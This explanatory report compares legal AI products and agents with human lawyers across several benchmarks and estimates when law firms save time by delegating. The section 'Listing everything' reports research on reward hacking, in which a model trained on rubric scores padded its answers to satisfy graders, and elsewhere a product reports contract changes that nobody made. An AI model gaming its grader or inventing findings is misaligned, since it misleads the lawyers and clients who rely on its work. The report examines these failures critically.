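In other cases the lawyers had missed something. One question asked how many lawyers represented Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, at a deposition, where a witness answers questions under oath outside court. The lawyers answered three, because page 2 of the transcript lists three lawyers from her own law firm. But on page 14, lawyers from a second firm explain that they also represent her as chief executive, which brings the total to five. Vincent AI was the only product to find this.

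The extraction question closest to LAB's assignments required 40 items from three credit agreements. CoCounsel got 61.7% of them right, the lawyers 39.2% and Harvey 36.7%. Lawyers find this kind of work hard too, so an agent's mistakes on it don't show that a lawyer would have avoided them.

The lawyers did best at reading a marked-up contract. Given a PDF in which the other side had added one clause, they found the clause and explained its effect in a few lines. Harvey's product also reported changes that nobody had made, and Vincent AI asked for separate copies of the old and new versions.

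Vendors could withdraw a product from any task before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks after Vals AI had written the report, Harvey withdrew from the search of company filings, and vLex withdrew from the chronologies. The published AI scores are therefore only those that vendors allowed, and they probably make the products look better than they are. At least one of the vendors is also a customer of Vals AI.

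These products are now almost two years old. The lawyers' answers should go out of date more slowly, so Vals AI could learn a good deal by running current agents on the same 240 questions and comparing their scores with the lawyers' existing ones.

### Legal research, graded by people

An LLM judge might favour the long answers that language models write. The second report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025), used human graders instead. A US law firm supplied lawyers experienced in research, who answered 200 questions on US law. They again had two weeks and could use any tool that did not rely on generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two graders marked each answer on the accuracy of its substance (50%), the quality of its sources (40%) and whether it was fit to share with a colleague or client (10%).

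The lawyers scored 69% overall. Three legal research products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78%, and all four beat the lawyers on each of the three measures. Vals AI again thinks the lawyers lost points for short answers, though the lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products did. People graded these answers, so the lawyers' lower scores can't be due to an LLM judge. But graders in both studies used reference answers that rewarded completeness.

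One of the lawyers' worst results fits this explanation. They scored 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organisations, because they gave the definition in the statute and one court ruling without explaining the exceptions. The AI products scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers' knowledge of the business decided the result on another question, which asked what remedies California law gives if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised that the question was about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products, some of which thought it was about real estate, scored between 3% and 80%.

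Vals AI also reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of nine points where they were ahead. Together, these figures imply that AI led by about 21 points overall, but the products' overall scores were only five to nine points above the lawyers'. Vals AI may have calculated the question-by-question figures by comparing the lawyers with the best of the four AI answers to each question, which would give AI four chances to win.

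Questions involving the law of more than one state were hard for the lawyers too. There were only 14 such questions, but scores on them were 14 points lower on average, and ChatGPT was the only participant whose score did not fall. The agents' trouble with conflicting authorities on Legal Research Bench may therefore arise partly because such questions are hard for anyone.

As in February, vendors limited what the study could cover. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public.

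### Blind choices between two documents

Both Vals reports graded short answers. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to LAB because it asks for finished work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years' experience on average, turned their own past work into tasks. Each task has a request, the document the expert produced and often some reference files. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the human's document and the models' without being told which was which, though they may sometimes have recognized a model's work by its style. Each comparison took them more than an hour on average, against a median of less than two minutes in JudgmentBench.

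Across the 220 tasks in the published set, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model of September 2025, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time. Lawyers are one of the 44 occupations, but Patwardhan and colleagues show the result for lawyers only in a chart, without giving the number in the text. That result rests on five tasks. If a model reliably won some tasks and lost others, the standard error could be as high as 22 points, so the chart is weak evidence about legal work.

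The results for all occupations are more informative. A second group of experts reviewed the documents with which GPT-5 had lost, and rated about 3% catastrophic and about another quarter unfit for use. Most often, they judged the document usable but worse than the human expert's, so a loss often doesn't mean that the model's work was unusable. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first group and preferred GPT-5's version.

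Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save an expert who checks its work and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's own time

The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, by their own estimates, and checking a model's document took 109. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the expert and won outright 39.0% of the time. With the checking and repeated work included, an expert using GPT-5 finished only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone. Even if GPT-5 had always won, the expert would have been only about three and a half times as fast, because checking would still have taken 109 minutes.

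GDPval scores have since risen. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.2. These are OpenAI's scores for its own models, and they cover all 44 occupations, so they don't show that GPT-5.4 matches lawyers 83% of the time.

Artificial Analysis runs an independent version, on which Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857. With that gap, graders should prefer Claude's work over Muse's about 51% of the time. But the scale is anchored to a model, so the ratings can't show whether either model does better or worse than a human professional.

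Another difference is that GDPval tasks give the model the full context, while a LAB agent gets about fifty words of instructions and has to work out the rest. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### CoCoBench

Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the AI product CoCounsel, compared its own product with experts' work. *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (Alexander, 2026) describes its benchmark, CoCoBench, which has hundreds of tasks written by attorneys. Each task has a request in a practitioner's words, supporting documents and a model answer that attorneys drafted and reviewed. More than 100 legal experts contributed to the benchmark. In one task, written by a former antitrust partner at a large US firm, a client sends the antitrust complaint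 that names it as a defendant and asks what defences it has. The agent gets only the complaint, and must research the law on each claim and defence and write a memo for the client.

In August 2026, Alexander reported that CoCounsel Legal finished each of 50 complex tasks in under eight minutes. The company estimated that each task would take a lawyer about six hours. Experienced attorneys assessed the work for correctness, completeness, readability and overall fitness for professional use, and judged it stronger than the expert's model answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

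That is a high standard, because the experts' answers were drafted and reviewed to serve as examples of good work. An associate's first draft would probably lose to them more often than not. On the other 60% or so, the expert's answer was as good or better, but Alexander does not separate the ties from the losses or give a figure for how much of the weaker work was still usable.

His account leaves out how many attorneys took part and whether they knew which answer came from the product. An attorney who knew could favor her employer's product without meaning to, or look harder for its mistakes. Even if the review was blind, a result of 40% on 50 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 54%.

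The comparison of six hours with eight minutes also leaves out the time a lawyer needs to review the agent's work. Alexander warns that a real case cited for something it does not support can be more dangerous than an invented one, because the citation looks right. To find such an error, a lawyer has to read the cited passage, and a memo on several claims and defences may cite dozens of cases.

### Lawyers working with AI

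A firm that uses an agent will usually have a lawyer check the result, so the most useful comparison is between lawyers with an agent's help and lawyers without it. Randomised trials make that comparison by assigning people to either group by chance.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, ran such a trial with 66 law students. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. In these cases, companies that had bought unpaid debts sued the debtors in Los Angeles. A reviewer must check the files, about 55 pages per case, against seven legal requirements, such as whether the company sued within four years of the last payment. After 80 minutes of training, each student had up to ten minutes per case. One group also saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations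 from the files.

Students were right 5.3 percentage points more often with the assistant than without it, and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Worledge and colleagues also scored the assistant alone on the same cases, so its results can be compared with those of students working with and without it.

| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
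| Last payment date proved and claim in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance proved when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant beat the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students who used it did slightly better than the assistant alone on most requirements, though that gain was not statistically significant, and worse on the last one in the table. The aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

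The study's second human baseline is the court's own record. Among 92 cases sampled from requests for judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment, and the court had rejected none of them. The unaided students, in their own set of cases, rejected 73% of those with such defects. The court's attorneys had an average of four minutes per case and no standard checklist, while the students had up to ten minutes and a list of every requirement. An AI system that beat the court's record could therefore still do worse than a careful person with more time. At a law firm, the associate's score would also depend on whether she wrote the Crestview report over three days or overnight.

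Worledge and colleagues also summarise two earlier trials. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some of 59 law students access to GPT-4 for drafting assignments, and found that it saved a lot of time but made little or no difference to quality. In a trial by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality. The type of help evidently matters. Highlights and quotations direct readers to the source, whereas readers given a summary may still have to read the whole complaint.

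The participants in all three trials were students, and the systems in the first two date from 2024 or earlier. The assistant in the default judgment trial ran on GPT-4.1. No participant had to review a long report like those LAB requires, where the reader has to notice if the agent left out a contract.

### Which results can be compared?

| Study | Whose work it compares | Time people had | How the work was graded |
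|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, February 2025 | Lawyers alone, AI products alone | Two weeks to reply | LLM judge, using law firms' answers |
| Vals AI, October 2025 | Lawyers alone, AI products alone | Two weeks to reply | Lawyers and librarians, blind |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts alone, models alone | About seven hours per task, by their own estimate | Experts choosing between documents, blind |
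| Alexander | Attorneys' model answers, CoCounsel alone | About six hours per task, by the company's estimate | Experienced attorneys |
| Worledge and colleagues | Students alone, AI alone, students with AI | Ten minutes per case | Majority of three trained annotators |

Within each study, people and AI did the same tasks under the same grading, so their scores can be compared directly. Across studies, only the direction of a result can be compared. Both Vals reports found that lawyers lose points for short answers, and this held under two grading methods, but the reports' percentages can't be compared because their questions and scoring differ.

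GDPval and CoCoBench both measure how often experts prefer AI's work to another expert's. Experts preferred GPT-5's work outright 39.0% of the time on GDPval, and CoCounsel's nearly 40% of the time on CoCoBench. The two benchmarks used different tasks, judges and standards of human work, so the similar figures don't show whether the two systems are equally good.

The lawyers' scores in the first Vals report are probably a poor guide to how an associate would do on LAB. Those lawyers met 50% to 80% of the required points, while Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria on LAB. An associate who met 80% of Crestview's 57 criteria would miss about 11, and at that rate she would almost never complete a LAB task, whereas Argon completed 27% of them. But the lawyers in the Vals study were answering brief questions from what looked like an ordinary client, and had little reason to write down everything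 they knew. An associate who writes a report for a $458 million deal knows that the partner expects it to be complete. To match Argon, she could miss only about two criteria per task, and nobody has tested whether she would.

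## What can a high score fail to show?

If next year's best agent completes half of LAB's private tasks, it might still complete a much smaller share of the work in a law firm's own matters, partly because of how developers now train models for this kind of work.

### Training towards the test

At LAB's launch, Grupen and colleagues pointed out that developers could use each criterion as a reward signal in training. Harvey did something close to this with Tenet, its first model of its own, announced in August 2026. Harvey started from Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and post-trained it, which means training it further on one kind of task.

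The training material was about 1,750 assignments built like LAB's, each with a short request from a partner, a closed folder of files and a rubric of about 50 criteria. According to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*, Harvey hired lawyers, some through data companies Mercor and Snorkel, to invent disputes and case files. Software generated part of the material, and experts reviewed and corrected it. Harvey used no customer data.

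For each assignment, the model made eight separate attempts. An LLM judge marked every attempt against the rubric, and the software calculated a reward:

reward = (weight × share of criteria met) + (weight × number of legal issues solved) + a bonus if every criterion is met

The software then adjusted the model to make the better attempts in each group of eight more likely. On an assignment like Crestview, a report that overlooked the Pinnacle licence would lose a little of the first part, one issue from the second, and the whole bonus. Harvey also slightly favoured shorter documents. The training took about two months on roughly 150 specialised chips.

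Fireworks AI, which ran the training with Harvey, published the scores before and after.

| Test | Who wrote the tasks | Kimi K3 | Tenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB, private tasks | Harvey | 10.8% | 19.7% |
| LAB in-house contracting, private tasks | Harvey | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| APEX-Agents, corporate law | Corporate lawyers, for Mercor | 58.8% | 74.0% |
| RedlineBench | Crosby's lawyers | 49.3% | 55.5% |

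Harvey stresses the last two rows because Tenet was not trained on either test. But only part of the APEX-Agents gain comes from training. Kimi K3 scored 58.8% in Mercor's harness, and Harvey tested Tenet in a different one. When Harvey ran Kimi K3 in that same harness without the added training, it scored 67.5%. So the harness accounts for 8.7 points of the gain and training for the other 6.5. Mercor also helped build Tenet's training data, and Harvey helped develop APEX-Agents, so the two companies are not entirely independent of each other.

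The LAB comparison has a similar flaw. Harvey ran Tenet itself, with an added tool for declaring a task finished, but took Kimi K3's score from Vals AI. After Vals AI adopted the repaired tasks and a harness with such a tool, Kimi K3's score rose to 12.92%. Tenet's score might have risen with the repairs too, so a fair comparison would require rerunning both models under the same rules. The contracting result covers 50 tasks, so each task is worth two percentage points.

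The RedlineBench result is the clearest evidence that the training taught something general. Crosby's lawyers wrote the rubrics, and Harvey used Crosby's harness and judging. Tenet gained 6.2 points there, a much smaller improvement than on LAB, where its score nearly doubled.

Harvey has since repeated the exercise with a stronger starting model, Muse Spark Open, which Vals AI had measured at 25.00% on LAB on 30 October. On 25 November, 何 (2026) reported in *Harvey AI評測新突破 法律代理測試通過率首度衝破三成* that Harvey's post-trained version completed more than 30% of LAB's tasks. If Harvey used the same 120 tasks and similar grading, the training enabled the model to complete at least six more tasks.

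#### What held-out tasks can rule out

Harvey tested the model Tenet on LAB's private tasks, known as a held-out set. A good score on such tasks makes it unlikely that the model memorised the answers. But the score doesn't show that the model would do as well on work from another source, because the same company wrote the training and test tasks to the same design.

A model that has practised on 1,750 similar assignments will have learned, for example, to include the severity ratings and timeline that Crestview's rubric requires but its instruction omits. Some of this is real skill, since associates also learn what partners expect. But some may be familiarity with one company's idea of a good memo, which would help less at a firm whose partners want two pages for the board.

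In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, practice in the imaginary law firm nearly doubled one agent's success on unseen tasks there, which gives some idea of how much familiarity can raise a score. Some of the instructions the agent wrote for itself, such as how to read a clause by its effect, would be useful anywhere, but others concerned how this firm classified its matters and would not help at a firm with a different system.

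#### Listing everything

A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric in ways that make its work worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science questions with rubric scores as the reward. They then had three leading models judge its answers against the original model's. On the medical questions, the judges preferred the trained model 85.8% of the time when they had the rubric, but preferred the original 78.4% of the time when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness.

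The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain, but much harder to list every way it could be wrong or bloated.

LAB's all-pass rule prevents one version of this problem, because a single missed criterion fails the task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when a reward averages over criteria, a response can miss a critical one and make up the loss on easier ones. But under either rule, extra material usually doesn't lower the score. A 60-page Crestview report that summarised every clause in all 19 files would meet any criterion that only requires a point to appear, and the partner would have to find the nine real issues in it.

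The hallucination check on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard catches false additions but not true, irrelevant ones. Lawyers' preferences might not catch them either, since the lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to prefer longer answers. The effect may be weaker in law because Harvey gives shorter documents a small advantage and Tenet is a far larger model than the one Mahmoud and colleagues trained. Lawyers could test this by comparing documents by Tenet and Kimi K3 without seeing the rubric and measuring how much of each they would delete.

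### Fictional files with planted problems

Graders can tell what an agent missed only if they know what was there, so Harvey planted the problems in LAB's fictional files. This makes the tasks different from real matters.

Unlike real data rooms, LAB's files always contain a problem to find. A real data room may contain forty contracts and no change-of-control problem, and the right report would then be half a page. An agent used to folders with nine planted issues might report harmless clauses as risks. Adding a few LAB tasks with nothing wrong in the files would test for this.

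A high score also doesn't show that an agent can handle very large sets of files. The median public task has seven source files, while a large acquisition can involve thousands. Harvey has partly addressed this with its imaginary law firm, whose files contain about 108 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its Tenet announcement also reports results from LAB Diligence, a test in which a single task can involve up to 80 million tokens of documents. No model in an ordinary harness met more than 43.8% of the criteria. The open model GLM-5.2 reached 46.1% in a harness that let it assign parts of the files to other agents, and 60.1% after further training in that harness. The best agents on the original LAB tasks meet about 96%. The tests use different rubrics, so the gap doesn't reflect size alone, but it is a strong reason not to assume that an agent that does well with a small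 set of files will do well with a very large one.

The facts in a LAB task also stay fixed, and the task ends when the agent hands in its report. Crestview's buyer is purchasing all the shares, so the agent can rightly set aside many of the plain assignment clauses. If the buyer decided on the third day to purchase only the software business and leave the company behind, the contracts would have to move to a new owner, and the clauses the agent set aside would become the main problem. An associate would then have to work out which parts of her report were still correct.

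A LAB agent also cannot ask anyone a question. DLawBench, which uses simulated clients, and the Singapore benchmark that Sehwag describes partly fill this gap. The paper on *Legal Research Bench* reports the same gap in its own test and proposes that future tests measure whether agents admit uncertainty, ask for clarification or leave a decision to a person.

That paper also explains why such tests leave out much of a lawyer's job. All-pass grading needs questions with objective answers, which excludes strategy, client counselling, negotiation and judgement under uncertainty. Sometimes the best advice is to skip the work. If one small loan were the only serious obstacle to the Crestview purchase, a partner might suggest that the buyer repay it at closing, and nobody would need to analyse that lender's consent rights. An agent told to write the analysis gets no credit for suggesting repayment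 unless the rubric's author thought of it.

The artificial setting can also make the work harder than real practice, where an agent could look up a statute, call the client or show a partner a rough draft. A firm cannot tell from the score alone which effect is larger.

### Work that large firms don't do

LAB draws on the work of associates at large, mostly American firms, though Harvey says the benchmark is expanding to more countries and practice areas. For now, a high LAB score is weak evidence that an agent can do a small-town family lawyer's work well, and even weaker evidence that it can give good advice to people who have no lawyer.

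In November 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures published a test of that last kind. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), legal-aid experts helped write 504 scenarios about civil legal problems in six US states, and the published results cover half of them. GPT-5 played the person seeking help. The model under test could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and an automated grader scored the conversation against the experts' rubrics.

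The 23 models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing the person to a particular service, such as the right legal-aid office or a court's self-help centre. They often fell back on national directories, which 21 of the models included in at least 70% of their final answers. A tenant in Louisiana with a week to answer an eviction notice would then have to work out which of the listed offices serves her area.

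No model reached 80%, Vals AI's standard for a dependable first contact. Qwen 3.8 Max had the best overall score, 76.37%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 74.94%, a gap within the margin of error, but ranked 20th of 33 agents on Vals AI's October LAB board. Similarly, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 72.14% on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), which has 262 questions on US immigration law, but completed only 9.17% of LAB's tasks, behind 20 other agents.

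The new order shows that a model's place on LAB's leaderboard is a poor guide to whether a legal-aid office should use it. It doesn't prove that some models know more about poor people's legal problems and others more about mergers, because these tests also differ from LAB in format. They grade conversations or answers and give partial credit, while LAB grades finished files and gives none.

### One attempt per task

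An agent that completes 25% of tasks could be completing the same quarter of the tasks every time, or it could have a one-in-four chance on each. One run of the benchmark cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters a great deal to a firm.

Take two agents and LAB's 120 private tasks. Agent A always completes the same 30 tasks and never completes the other 90. Agent B has a 25% chance on every task, each time it tries. If p is the chance of success on a task, then over five attempts:

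chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

chance of five successes = p⁵

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from one run | 25% | 25% |
| Tasks completed at least once in five attempts | 25% | 76% |
| Tasks completed on all five attempts | 25% | 0.1% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Researchers call the second row pass@5 and the third pass^5. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) explains that a large gap between the two means success depends heavily on chance. The last row uses a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², which is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 when every attempt has a 50% chance of success.

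A firm could learn which assignments Agent A handles and give it only those. It could not do this with Agent B, because one good report would not help the firm predict whether the next report of the same kind would be good.

Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. On APEX-Agents, earlier in the year, the best agent completed 24% of tasks on the first attempt, and agents given up to eight attempts completed about 40%. With eight attempts, an agent like A would still have completed 24%, and one like B would have completed 89%. The actual result is closer to A's, which suggests that most failures on that test were not due to bad luck.

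The other result comes from LAB, where Fireworks AI repeated identical runs on 100 public tasks and the number completed typically varied by about 2.5. An agent like A would show no variation. An agent with a 12% chance on every task, the average score of one model in that experiment, would vary by about 3.2. A variation of 2.5 would fit an agent that never completes 75 of the tasks and completes each of the other 25 about half the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. This is only a rough inference, because the judges also add some variation. But if it is right, an agent that has completed a LAB task once has only about an even chance of completing it again.

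Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency directly, though not on legal work. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on a set of general research tasks and a customer-service simulation. All the models had low outcome consistency, and overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose a lot. Many models also did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instruction without changing its meaning. LAB gives each task only one wording, so its scores don't show whether an agent would do as well if another partner asked for the Crestview report in different words.

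Artificial Analysis runs each LAB task once, and Legal Research Bench ran each question once per model, so neither can measure consistency. Repeating the runs would not be very expensive. At the $10.55 per task that Vals AI reports for Gemini 4 Argon, five runs of all 120 tasks would cost about $6,300, plus the cost of the judges.

### Who builds, pays for and profits from the tests?

Harvey writes LAB's tasks and sells software that people judge partly by LAB's results. Since August it has also made models that compete on LAB. The Next Web reports that OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, and that Harvey pays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to handle its customers' work. Harvey's own cheaper model, Tenet, would reduce those payments, so Harvey has a financial interest in Tenet doing well on LAB.

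Other companies involved in the benchmark also have a stake in it. At the launch, Grupen and colleagues thanked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral, which all make models that LAB ranks, for their contributions. They also thanked Mercor, Snorkel and Fireworks, which sell the data and computing that developers need to train for such tests. As LawNext noted, whether LAB becomes a shared standard will depend on how much Harvey lets outsiders shape it.

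The early results show no sign of favouritism towards OpenAI, an investor in Harvey. In Harvey's own first run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished well behind a model from Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether a later change favoured OpenAI. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, Artificial Analysis worked with Harvey to build the version with the hallucination rule. An OpenAI model now leads that version's board, while OpenAI had no model in the top eleven in November on Vals AI's board, which has no such rule. There is a good independent reason for the rule, since lawyers dislike made-up statements, and there is no evidence that anyone chose it to help OpenAI. Readers can judge its effect because Artificial Analysis publishes the share of criteria met and the number of hallucinations beside the final score.

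Outside runs are a good check on whether Harvey reports its scores honestly. Using its own harness, prompts and judge, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 within a point of Harvey's result. Harvey's own models still lack this check. Tenet is not among the 33 agents on Vals AI's October board, and the score above 30% for the post-trained Muse Spark Open comes from Harvey itself.

Outside testers cannot show whether the tasks reward good legal work just by running them, because every tester uses Harvey's rubrics. To judge that, people need to read the rubrics. Harvey published most of the tasks, so Geng and Liu could run them in other harnesses, and Zhu and colleagues could find faulty criteria. Outsiders cannot check the private tasks that produce the rankings in this way, and Harvey cannot show those tasks to critics without also showing them to developers.

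One solution is for someone else to write the private tasks. Vals AI did so for Legal Research Bench, using 15 attorneys with an average of 15 years' experience. They spent about four hours on each question, for a total of roughly 1,650 hours. To check the LLM judge, Vals AI also had three attorneys mark 341 criteria. The judge's marks matched the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the criteria, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%. Vals AI has commercial interests too, since it licenses questions to outside parties and has had at least one legal AI vendor as a customer. But it doesn't sell a legal assistant or train a model that its test ranks.

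## How can a law firm use these results to decide what to delegate?

Harvey built LAB partly to help firms decide what to delegate. At the launch, Grupen and colleagues wrote that the scores would also help firms estimate the return on their AI spending. After the first scores came out, they added that firms should match the model to the kind of task.

A firm that delegated only the tasks an agent completes without missing a criterion would delegate almost nothing, because even the leading agents fail most tasks and nobody knows in advance which ones they will complete. But a flawed draft can still save time if a lawyer can find and fix the flaws quickly. How long she spends checking matters even when the draft is perfect, because delegating can waste time if she has to reread the whole folder before she trusts the result.

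### What firms do now

Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that gave details of their technology used AI tools made for legal work in 2025. Firms chose which questions to answer, so those without such tools may have skipped this one. A wider 2025 survey by the International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) found more caution. Of the nearly 600 firms surveyed, 80% were using or exploring generative AI, mostly through pilots, according to Law360's *Law Firms Embrace AI, But Full Deployment Remains Rare*.

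In a 2026 survey covered by The Daily Record (2026), 15% of legal respondents said their organisation measured its return on AI, 42% said it did not, and 43% were unsure. The D.C. Bar cites another survey, by the legal software company 8am, in which firms named data security (46%), ethical issues (42%) and lack of trust in the results (39%) as the main things slowing their use of AI. Benchmark scores are mostly relevant to the last concern, trust in the results.

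Pilots of AI tools are expensive. A panellist at a 2026 conference pointed out that the people who test these tools often do so at the expense of billable work (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* argued in early 2025 that only the largest firms could afford to try several products side by side, and that even their lawyers were beginning to suffer from "pilot-fatigue".

The Australian law firm Allens has published its method for testing models. It asks each model 30 difficult questions from ten practice areas, repeating each question three times to see how much the answers vary, and its own lawyers mark them. In the 2025 edition (Allens, 2025), 23 senior lawyers gave up to five points for substance, three for citations and two for clarity. Each question is a single prompt with no folder of documents to search, so the results measure knowledge of Australian law better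 than fitness for a long assignment. Repeated runs and marking by practising lawyers would work equally well in a test of agents.

### When does delegation save time?

This example uses invented hours for an assignment like the Crestview report. A lawyer needs 10 hours to write the report from scratch and have a colleague check it. An agent's draft takes 4 hours to review, plus 3 hours to repair if it fails. The example assumes that 27% of drafts need no repair, which is Gemini 4 Argon's all-pass rate in Vals AI's run.

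expected time = review time + (1 − all-pass rate) × repair time

expected time = 4 + 0.73 × 3 ≈ 6.2 hours

Delegation therefore saves about 3.8 hours, even though the agent fails nearly three-quarters of the time. Changing one figure at a time shows which ones matter.

| Change to the example | Expected hours |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| The agent passes 50% of the time | 5.5 |
| The agent never passes | 7.0 |
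| Review takes 3 hours | 5.2 |
| Repair takes 8 hours | 9.8 |
| Review takes 8 hours | 10.2 |

The all-pass rate has surprisingly little influence on the time saved. Raising it from 27% to 50% would be a large advance on the leaderboards, but it saves only about 40 minutes, less than a reviewer saves by finishing an hour sooner. But the saving disappears if the reviewer has to reread most of the folder.

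Repair time depends on what went wrong. A severity rating that is too low takes a minute to fix, but a report on the wrong arbitration award has to be rewritten from scratch. If one failed draft in five needs the full 10 hours and the rest need 3, the average repair takes 4.4 hours and the total rises to 7.2 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues' formula for GDPval assumes that the expert redoes the whole job after every failed draft, which here would bring the total to 11.3 hours, more than the work takes without an agent. A firm can use near-pass rates to estimate roughly how many failures are narrow, but only its own lawyers can time the repairs.

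The 27% is also only a rough guess for any particular firm. A partner may accept a report that misses a criterion, which would make the true figure higher. Vals AI does not check separately for invented statements, and checking for them would make the figure lower.

The savings also depend on who reviews the draft. Suppose the lawyer who writes from scratch costs $400 an hour, the rate assumed in every example below, so her 10 hours cost $4,000. If a partner at $800 an hour takes 6.2 hours to review and repair the agent's draft, that costs about $4,950. The firm saves 3.8 hours but spends about $950 more.

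### The errors that review misses

So far the reviewer finds every error. If she doesn't, the firm or its client eventually pays for some of them, and the comparison needs another term:

extra expected loss = (chance of a serious error after delegation and review − chance of one in the lawyer's own finished work) × cost of the error

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of agents' drafts contain a serious error, such as the overlooked Pinnacle licence, and that reviewers catch the error in 80% of those drafts. Then 2% of the finished reports contain a serious error. If the rate for reports lawyers write themselves is 1%, delegation adds one percentage point of risk. It also saves 3.8 hours, worth about $1,520.

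| Assignment | Cost of a serious error | Extra expected loss | Value of time saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine supplier contracts | $20,000 | $200 | $1,520 | $1,320 gain |
| Crestview, 4 hours of review | $200,000 | $2,000 | $1,520 | $480 loss |
| Crestview, 5 hours of review, which catches nine errors in ten | $200,000 | $0 | $1,120 | $1,120 gain |

The agent is the same in all three rows. With $200,000 at stake, delegation stops saving money once it adds more than about 0.8 percentage points of risk. One more hour of review makes delegation worthwhile again, if that hour catches as many errors as assumed.

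A leaderboard doesn't provide either probability. No published study appears to have measured how many errors lawyers catch when they review LAB documents, or how many they leave in documents they write themselves. In the default judgment trial, students accepted some of the assistant's mistakes even though each case was only about 55 pages long.

Some errors are also easier to catch than others. A reviewer can catch an invented consent requirement by opening the contract the report names. To catch an overlooked contract, she has to list the contracts in the folder before reading the report, which takes much less time than analysing them.

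This suggests delegating parts of an assignment. For Crestview, the agent could extract the change-of-control and assignment clauses from all 19 files into a table, with a quotation and page number for each, and the associate could decide what they mean for the deal. She can check a quotation in seconds, but to check advice on which lender to approach first, she would have to work through the problem herself.

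### What the agent costs

In May 2026, the best model in Harvey's first run cost about $50.90 and took roughly 22 minutes per task. Vals AI listed much lower prices for several leading models on 19 November. The last column shows how much lawyer time each price would buy at the assumed rate of $400 an hour.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task | Equivalent lawyer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
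| Claude Opus 4.7 (Harvey, May) | 7.1% | $50.90 | 22 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.08% | $10.55 | 29 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Muse Ember | 25.00% | $0.12 | 6 minutes | 1 second |
| Muse Spark Open | 25.00% | $13.63 | 3 hours 59 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Inkling 2 Small | 21.67% | $1.23 | 22 minutes | 11 seconds |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | $7.33 | 50 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.17% | $21.81 | 58 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

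The fall in price is approximate because the tasks and the harness changed between May and November. Agents have not become reliably faster, but a lawyer can do other work while waiting for them.

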